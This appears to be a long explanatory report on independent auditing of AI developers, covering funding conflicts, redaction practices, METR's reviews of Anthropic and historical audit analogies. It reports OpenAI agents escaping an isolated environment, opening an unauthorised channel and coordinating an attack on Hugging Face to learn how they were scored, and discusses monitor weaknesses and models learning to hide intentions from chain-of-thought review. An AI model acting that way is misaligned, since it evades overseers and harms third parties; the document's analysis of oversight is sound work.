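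Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will also evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic's own criteria for an independent evaluator include owning no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic concedes that paying one's own evaluator is not ideal and says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it another reason not to alarm them.

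Goodfire has a different arrangement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties to the companies they examine. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard contracts so that a company can't shop around for an auditor who asks for less.

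### How long they have

A shortage of time led the investigators in METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in to rely heavily on AI agents. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit at first had two days on site at OpenAI, which then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they handed a great deal of the analysis to the agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, Mother Jones reports.

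Three people for six days is 18 person-days on site. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, or about two person-years, and will write two reports. Transluce will have six weeks, which may lead to eight more in early 2027. A short visit can still be productive if the task is narrow enough. In an earlier project, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR.

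Even a long assessment goes out of date because companies constantly change their models, software and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to treat it as expired once those conditions change. For example, a finding that a monitor works might hold only until the company next updates the monitor or the model. GovAI recommends that assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least once a quarter.

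### Who decides what they publish

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as October 5. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by October 8, a week before it announced the METR agreement. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

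The terms Anthropic gave METR do not apply to its other evaluators. It has three tiers:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
2. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may criticise in public.
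3. METR, so far alone in the third tier, has similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

Anthropic says it wants to approve reports by new evaluators while they are learning how its models work, and it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the current review. This is a reasonable way to catch mistakes. But a favourable report that needed Anthropic's approval is weaker evidence than the same report from METR, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

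OpenAI's power to ask for delays is also a problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessment in September, including that companies should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less sense for evidence that a model deceives its users, who can't protect themselves until they hear about it. Companies also replace their models so often now that a model could be gone before a delay of a few months ends. And Transluce may not tell the public anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

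### Auditors by December 31

OpenAI says its assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies made in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. According to the December 2026 Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House has since set deadlines for six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX), which have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

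The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before those standards are due. An auditor checks a company against a stated standard, so the first contracts may have to leave open what the auditors will check, or let each company decide that with the firm it has just hired. The companies also have less than four weeks left to hire them, which favours large consulting firms that can supply people immediately.

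### Changing who pays, in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution each year. Each plant hired its own auditor, who sent the results to the state's environmental regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the regulator, involving 473 plants.

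About half of the plants, picked at random, came under new rules. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers soon repeated the measurements at some of the plants, which the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept hiring auditors as before.

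Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The back-checks showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

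The plants under the new rules then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. The regulator had not changed the pollution limits, but owners of dirty plants could no longer count on a favorable report.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't cleanly separate their effects. It also relied on measurements that others could repeat. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get about the same number, and if they don't, someone has made a mistake or lied. AI evaluators lack such a measurement and can honestly disagree about the same transcripts, so back-checks would work better for narrower questions, such as whether a refusal rate is correct or whether staff reviewed every alert. Central payment doesn't depend on exact measurement, so it should be easier to copy.

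### Rating agencies and accountants

Credit rating agencies are the standard example of what can go wrong when companies pay for their own assessments. Before 2008, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid an agency to rate how safe they were. As the policy analyst Keller Scholl recounts in an opinion piece about AI auditing (Scholl, *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*), if one agency hesitated to give the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor. The agencies were officially certified, but a strict agency would lose customers at once, while any penalty for an inaccurate rating was years away and too small to threaten the agency.

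The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's or others later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that received the top rating that year. The commission blamed flawed computer models and a lack of resources as well as the way banks paid for ratings. AI evaluators could easily have the same problems with models and resources, even if nobody paid them.

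Company accounts are a less extreme case. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but since the Enron scandal a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, has inspected the auditors of companies listed in the United States. In its 2024 inspections, it found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 39% of the audits it examined, down from 46% the year before. The rate was 20% at the four largest American audit firms.

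These figures sound worse than they are, because an auditor can have too little evidence for an opinion that is correct, and the inspectors deliberately look at riskier audits. Still, auditors often sign off on accounts without having done enough work, even though theirs is a mature profession with detailed standards, licences and regular inspections. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for AI evaluators, because nobody inspects them.

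### Would a market of auditors reward leniency?

Scholl argues against a proposal from Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom. Under Freedman's plan, a government would set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license private organisations to verify that AI developers meet them. Developers who chose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits. The verifiers would compete for the developers' business, which is supposed to push them to measure safety better.

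Scholl expects verifiers to compete on speed and cost rather than strictness, since a developer gains nothing by hiring a stricter verifier than the law requires. In some industries, customers would push for strictness. The buyer of a building wants a strict fire inspector because the buyer would bear the loss in a fire. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people who never bought it, so some customers may even prefer a developer with a lenient verifier.

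Penalties would have to be large to change this. Scholl mentions that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. Suppose a verifier earns $2 million a year from a developer that will leave if it fails the check. If the only punishment for leniency is a $745,000 fine, the verifier profits from being lenient even if regulators catch it every time. A ruined reputation can cost far more, as it did for Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, whose clients abandoned it. But Scholl says that governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business, because so few are left. They would probably protect AI verifiers too if there were only a handful.

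Licensing alone doesn't answer the objection, since the rating agencies had official approval too. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to take away an auditor's accreditation. It could use back-checks, as in Gujarat. If it re-examined four of the 40 findings an auditor made in a year, and half of the 40 were false, it would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false finding. If only one were false, the chance would be 10%. Back-checks would therefore be good at exposing habitual leniency, but could easily miss a single favour to an important client.

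Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies that sell to governments to carry explicit insurance for AI-related risks. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has its own reasons to want a strict auditor, at least for harms small enough for it to cover.

A more direct solution is to stop developers from choosing their auditors. Scholl objects that assigning auditors at random would destroy the competition that Freedman's plan relies on, because a verifier that can't win customers has no reason to improve. That is a serious problem for Freedman's plan, but less so for auditing in general. Auditors in Gujarat could not compete for plants, but in the second year they earned more for accurate readings, so they still had a reason to do well. A central fund for AI could likewise give more work to evaluators whose findings were later confirmed, although confirming them would be slower and more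 contentious than remeasuring a plant's smoke.

### Too few people

Random assignment requires a pool of evaluators, and the pool for AI is small. If three organisations were qualified to assess alignment at the six companies that signed up to the White House deadlines, each company would have a one in three chance of guessing its evaluator and would soon be assigned the same ones again. Evaluators also have different skills, so a lottery could send biosecurity experts to look for deception in training records, which would be no better than letting the company choose.

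Putting six people inside each of the six companies would take only 36 people, but they would need to understand how the most advanced models work and how tests of them go wrong, and the companies they would examine want to hire the same people. METR alone already works with Anthropic and OpenAI, and has run pilots with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The companies want to make it harder to share evaluators. According to The Indian Express, one measure under discussion in October would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but the most experienced evaluators could each serve only one company at a time.

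Money is becoming less of an obstacle. Besides the sums that Anthropic and Accenture have promised, METR said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Training specialists takes longer than raising money. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations pool their specialists. They also suggest an accreditation scheme that certifies auditors at several levels and in particular specialties, so that someone who knows only computer security could do that part of an audit.

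Evaluators can also use AI agents to get more done, as METR did in the Hugging Face inquiry, but then someone has to check the agents' work. Agents built on the model under investigation, or on a closely related one, might have the same faults.

Some rules that protect independence would make the shortage worse. A cooling-off period, for example, would prevent a safety researcher who left OpenAI from auditing it for some time, even though few outsiders would know better where to look for problems.

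## Reporting specialists' findings when evidence is withheld

An evaluator who has spent weeks inside a company writes for readers who have seen none of the material, and the company often removes part of the report before they read it. The report should state where material is missing, who removed it and why, what kind of evidence it was, and whether the conclusions depend on it, so that readers can still learn a good deal from what remains.

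Suppose, with invented details, a report on a company's monitoring states only that the company cut some passages for security reasons. Those passages could be a list of server names or the only test that went badly. This version would be much more useful:

> At the company's request, we removed the results of three of our eight tests because they show which attacks the monitoring misses. We think this is a fair reason. Our conclusion that the monitoring is weak depends mainly on those three tests. A reader who saw only the other five would probably think the monitoring was adequate.

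Readers still cannot check the conclusion, but they know not to judge the monitoring by the five published tests. They also know what to ask about if the company later says it has fixed the problem.

On October 14, 2026, METR set out its approach to working with AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that, under this approach, METR may disclose whether a company used its right to redact and whether any finding depends significantly on what the company removed. Reuters reports that METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. By then, METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year. It lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, and they differ a lot in how useful they are to readers.

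### Four criteria for judging a redaction

Anthropic's first report of this kind was a pilot about "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full text and the redacted text, and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged them by four criteria:

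1. **Scope:** how much the company removed, and what sort of material it was.
2. **Justification:** whether the evaluator agrees with the reasons the company gave in public.
3. **Balance:** whether the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
4. **Materiality:** whether any of the missing text bears on the evaluator's disagreements with the report.

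Anthropic did well on the first three. Its cuts were fairly small and covered how it filters training data, how it trains models, how successive models differ and how its internal research was going. It marked each cut in the text, and METR confirmed this, so readers could be reasonably sure the unmarked passages were intact. METR accepted that Anthropic made the cuts to prevent misuse and protect commercial information. It thought publishing the missing details would have done little for transparency or safety and might have done harm.

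METR considered only two of the cuts material to its assessment. One contained details of how Claude Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, which mattered because Anthropic wanted its conclusions to cover both models. The other was an estimate of how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power, so a big increase might have meant a big increase in ability. Anthropic added a description of this evidence to the public version at METR's suggestion. But METR could not directly verify the estimate, so readers who relied on METR on this point were relying on Anthropic.

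### An answer that changed when METR asked again

METR tried to reduce this dependence with an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that Anthropic had to confirm or explain. For example, Anthropic had to state whether it had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability, and whether anyone had seen the model perform badly on purpose.

One item concerned the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Evaluators search this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If a developer punishes a model for writing these signs down, the model may learn to leave them out and still behave just as badly. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of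 its report.

The public could not have found this mistake, because Anthropic's answers to the checklist are confidential and METR published only the questions. Anthropic later discussed the problem publicly in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether they would describe the same facts. Anthropic advertised for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist. This is some evidence that Anthropic had not invented its answers, but weaker evidence that the answers were right, since an honest employee can share the company's mistakes.

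The confidential exchange with METR improved Anthropic's report but also hid the report's original quality. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published review lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic fixed problems before anyone outside the exchange saw them.

METR (2026) published its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research alongside an updated version that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, and recommended the original review. This was useful to readers because they could see what was wrong with the report Anthropic had first released.

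One of the mistakes was in Anthropic's summary of a survey about how its staff used its models. The summary counted a missing answer to one question as a negative answer. METR also objected to the small sample and to how Anthropic framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a confidential supplement with the list of survey questions, details of follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results of internal monitoring. A risk report can therefore depend on evidence that readers never see, even if none of the report's text is blacked out.

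METR wrote that, based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

### Companies that could leave quietly

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, from early 2026, needed the cooperation of four rivals, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which let METR test internal models and read the models' chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control.

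A company's power to withhold evidence is hard to separate from the power to block criticism. If a company refuses to release the only transcript that supports a criticism, METR may be free to publish the criticism but unable to back it up. METR admitted that its public report left out some unflattering claims. Readers don't know how serious those claims were, so they should be careful about treating the report as a complete list of the problems METR found.

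A company that disliked its results could also withdraw without a public announcement. This may have made it easier to recruit four competitors for an exercise none of them had tried before. But readers cannot tell whether a fifth company left, and the companies with the worst results had the most reason to leave. The findings about the four that stayed may therefore make the industry look better than it is.

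### Publishing the evidence but not the prompts

In August 2026 METR published its inquiry into the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes how the agents escaped an isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate and coordinated an attack over several days. The investigators, who included a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They thought the agents had acted mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation, and less to steal the answers.

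Judging the agents' motive takes much more interpretation than counting them, so readers need to see what the agents wrote. METR had AI agents do much of the analysis and did not publish the prompts or code used. Another researcher could therefore disagree with METR's reading of a published passage, but could not rerun the search to see whether different instructions would have found different passages.

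### A critical review that Anthropic could have vetoed

For their October 2026 review of Anthropic's misalignment rating, Jurkovic and colleagues had much less material and worked under stricter terms. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or stop METR from publishing it. The reviewers disclosed this at the start and said Anthropic had made no redactions. They had changed some wording and improved a method after hearing Anthropic's comments, but had changed no conclusions.

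A company's power to veto a review makes published praise less convincing but published criticism more convincing. Anthropic could have blocked a review in which METR called Anthropic's report inadequate for ruling out misalignment, but it let METR publish the review.

The reviewers still agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, a reason that will weaken as models improve. Although readers couldn't see the withheld examples, the reviewers disclosed that these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker.

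### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's most ambitious review concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps to build the next, dangerous abilities could arrive with little time to prepare. Anthropic has set a threshold for this, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

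The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 140 person-days, compared with the 18 days on site that METR and its partner had for the Hugging Face inquiry.

Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it received:

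- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- historical data on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models
- figures for computing power, staff numbers and spending on AI agents
- internal surveys and analyses
- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously
- about 15 interviews with key staff, who could not discuss particularly sensitive topics

Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to run the unreleased models itself. METR therefore worked from Anthropic's records of how those models had performed.

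Most of the METR staff involved concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applied only to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that people can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most fitted the data about equally well.

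When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. It also warned that progress at Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look bigger than it was.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

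The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR got this number from interviews and informal polls on Slack, where people voted with emoji, and treated it as very loose evidence.

Even if the answers were accurate, a 12-fold speedup in people's own tasks could mean only a twofold speedup overall, because the total also depends on the work AI doesn't speed up. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work of building a model 12 times faster and leaves the other 45%, such as waiting for training runs, as slow as before. The whole job then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half. If AI sped up 90% of the work by the same factor, the whole job would be almost six times faster.

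### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR published a shorter review the same day, comparing its findings with Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version of that report, Anthropic had described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had also lowered its confidence in this assessment because models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests.

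The private version was less reassuring. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

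The public wording accurately described Anthropic's best guess. But most readers would not take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean "probably just under 2, and possibly over it". The difference matters more than usual because 2 was the threshold. An ordinary reader would have thought Anthropic was still some way below the threshold, when the company thought it might already have reached it.

The vaguer wording also does not seem to have protected any secret, since a rival who learned that the estimate was 1.97 would not learn how to achieve it. Under METR's third criterion, the public's interest in knowing the figure seems much stronger than the company's interest in withholding it. METR could point out the gap only because it had read both versions, and Anthropic deserves some credit for not using its redaction rights to remove the comparison.

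It is still not simple to determine whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Benzinga describes the August claim as a comparison with how fast the research would go without AI. On that definition, only the speed-up that comes from AI should count. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has made research about 1.8 times as fast. If progress has tripled, the same share gives about 2.6 times. Cotra, who is at METR but described this as her own reading, thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed the threshold. Readers can follow this reasoning, but they would need to see the evidence behind the 80% figure to judge whether it is right.

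### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

| Question | What METR could publish | What Anthropic kept back |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | Growth in the index, with error margins and alternative estimates | Key intermediate measures, and estimates of progress in algorithms |
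| How much of this is due to AI? | A guess of about 80%, with polls and interviews | Some of the evidence METR used to weigh other explanations |
| What might slow it down? | That METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months | Details of the possible bottlenecks |
| What happens next? | A warning that progress could speed up further | Forecasts for future models |

The redaction statement is thorough. It says that Anthropic made the cuts and quotes the company's reason, which was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It also says that the conclusions depend on the missing evidence, and METR included a table of what it could and could not discuss. Some cuts were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information, but METR says its descriptions cover every cut that was important to its conclusions.

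A full account of what was withheld could not make up for how much was missing. METR acknowledges that the report does not achieve evidence transparency and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. Withholding the evidence therefore matters more, because outside scientists might well have interpreted it differently.

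The cuts on bottlenecks are probably the most serious example. METR's view of them changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view. A second opinion would help here, but nobody outside can offer one without seeing the details.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy for increasingly capable models, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right choice, but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

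He also stressed that Anthropic had let METR see scores for unreleased models, interview researchers, and reach its own conclusions with complete freedom, and that many of those conclusions matched his own. He promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress.

McCandlish's argument is strong for a new training method, which a rival could copy, but weaker for a figure that shows only how fast something is improving. Readers cannot tell how much of the missing material is of each kind. Commercial motives were also unusually strong at the time. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever, according to *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, an Associated Press report published by NDTV.

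METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, whereas in 2025 it had told readers that the cuts to the sabotage report were reasonable on balance. METR also disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so its silence on a particular cut is not good evidence that it approved.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought a redacted report was better than no report. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the information. Lawmakers and their advisers could then read the full 100 pages without giving them to Anthropic's competitors.

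### What the access was worth

The unreleased models were probably the most valuable thing METR saw. Mowshowitz thinks their scores show that progress did not simply jump once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continue at its old pace, as someone who looked only at released models could argue. He notes that including the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic had finished training three of these models between July and October. METR also learned when each model had become available to most employees, which an outsider who follows product launches would miss. That date is the one that matters if the model is helping to build its successor.

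Those scores came from Anthropic, and METR could not rerun the tests on models it had no access to. It could compare the scores with other records and question the people who produced them. These checks should catch many honest mistakes, as they did with the training pressure in 2025, but a company determined to deceive METR could have altered the records too.

METR also had to drop its planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models' abilities and making them safe. Anthropic withdrew this part of the work midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. The public knows about the withdrawal only because METR disclosed it, and nobody outside Anthropic has checked how the company divides its computing power. METR also disclosed that one of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed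 the person's work.

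## Deciding how far to trust a check you cannot repeat

Readers cannot repeat METR's assessment of Anthropic because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Few people would have the training to judge that evidence anyway. Readers can still decide how far to trust METR, much as patients decide how far to trust a doctor whose reasoning they can't follow.

### When it is rational to rely on an expert

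The philosopher John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it can be rational to believe an expert whose evidence you cannot check. Suppose an expert has good evidence for a claim, and a layperson has none but has good reason to think the expert has done the necessary work. Hardwig thinks the layperson then has good reason to believe the claim, even if they could never understand the evidence. Otherwise most people's beliefs would be irrational, and would become more so as their society learned more than any one person could check.

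Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig gives the example of a particle physics paper with 99 authors. No single person could have done the experiment, and many authors on such papers don't know how their colleagues arrived at a particular number.

A layperson's belief in a claim is not evidence for it. If METR has good evidence that a risk is low, that evidence gets no stronger when a newspaper reports the conclusion and a million readers accept it. Hardwig points out that a chain of people who rely on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. In AI, that is sometimes the company under examination, as it was in 2025 for an estimate of computing power that METR could not verify.

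Hardwig also allows that a layperson can reasonably refuse to believe an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, won't admit a mistake or is covering for colleagues. He thinks these suspicions matter less among experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments and find the faults. Experts lose much of that protection when a company withholds the evidence. Even a professor of machine learning can't test the argument then, and has to ask about the evaluator's motives like everyone else.

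### Trust and trustworthiness

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". Companies and governments often say they want to build trust in AI, but she thinks this is the wrong goal because people who trust the wrong person can lose a great deal, as did investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff.

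Opinion polls are little help in deciding how far to trust a particular check. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, O'Neill cites a British poll in which 90% of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Those answers describe attitudes to whole professions, so a patient can't use them to judge whether a particular doctor is competent. Untrustworthy people also do their best to look trustworthy. O'Neill wants evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation that bears on the particular claim or promise.

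O'Neill thinks audits can give people a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence they can use. Some audits do only the first. She compares these to the long consent forms that patients sign without understanding, which protect the hospital but don't help the patient decide. A 186-page risk report could be just as unhelpful to an ordinary reader. O'Neill also observes that public trust generally fell during the twenty or thirty years in which institutions became more accountable. This casts doubt on the idea that more auditing automatically produces more trust, though it doesn't show that accountability caused the fall, since scandals and other events in the same period could also have done so.

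Cryptographic proofs remove some of the need for trust. As O'Neill says in her Reith lectures, people don't need to trust where they have proof. With a valid FlashProve proof, for example, a customer doesn't have to trust a company about which model answered, but most safety claims have no such proof.

### Six questions about an evaluator

Hardwig offers little guidance to a layperson who hears experts disagree. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman imagines a novice who has to choose between two experts and can't judge the subject directly. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the two experts' arguments, the views of other experts, and the pair's credentials, interests and track records. The first five questions below apply these to AI evaluators. The sixth is not on Goldman's list, but it follows from his concern with interests.

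1. Does the evaluator explain its reasons, and how well does it answer objections?
2. Do other evaluators agree, and did they reach their conclusions separately?
3. Who vouches for the evaluator's competence?
4. What does the evaluator stand to gain or lose from the result?
5. How often have its past findings turned out to be right?
6. Has it published findings that the company would have preferred to hide?

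A novice can learn something from a dispute between experts without following its technical steps. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman treats this sign with caution, because a well-coached speaker can seem better informed than they are. In AI there is often only one evaluator, but readers can read its exchanges with the developer. When METR questioned Anthropic's statement that training had put negligible pressure on a model's written reasoning, Anthropic rechecked and corrected the statement. That is some evidence of METR's competence, even for readers who don't know what the pressure was.

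Readers can learn less from an AI evaluator's credentials than from a doctor's, because no established body licenses AI evaluators. Even where such bodies exist, a credential is only as reliable as the people who award it. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had many credentials but doubtful expertise.

Interests are easier for outsiders to discover. Goldman cites a study of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may pay mainly for analyses of drugs they expect to do well, or leave disappointing results unpublished, so the difference need not come from dishonesty. In either case, a reader who sees only the published analyses would get too favourable a picture.

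An AI evaluator that needs a company's cooperation has reason to be gentle with it, while one that depends on donations from people who worry about AI has some reason to make the risks sound serious. Goldman warns that a whole research community can exaggerate the strength of its evidence to attract money, and outsiders will find this especially hard to notice because the experts they would consult share the bias.

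Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all, because anyone may later be able to answer a question that only experts can answer now. In his example, ordinary people in 2000 could not say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. The public can similarly check an evaluator's prediction that models will soon complete a certain kind of task. A claim that the risk of catastrophe is low is much harder to check, because a reckless company can avoid catastrophe for years by luck.

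Some philosophers doubt that this approach works. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on Goldman's problem. But people who have to decide whether to use or regulate a model can't wait for philosophers to settle the matter. A calculation with invented numbers can at least show which of the six questions deserve the most attention.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose 20% of developers' safety claims are false. An evaluator catches 70% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, the results would be:

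| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| True claims | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| All claims | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The evaluator passes 820 claims, of which 60 are false. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a claim is false from 20% to about 7%. A flag raises it to 78%, because 140 of the 180 flagged claims are false.

This assumes that the evaluator is really trying. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that it passes everything, perhaps because it is afraid of losing access. A false claim would then pass with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and a true one with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.965. After a pass, the chance that the claim is false is

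> (0.2 × 0.51) ÷ (0.2 × 0.51 + 0.8 × 0.965) ≈ 12%

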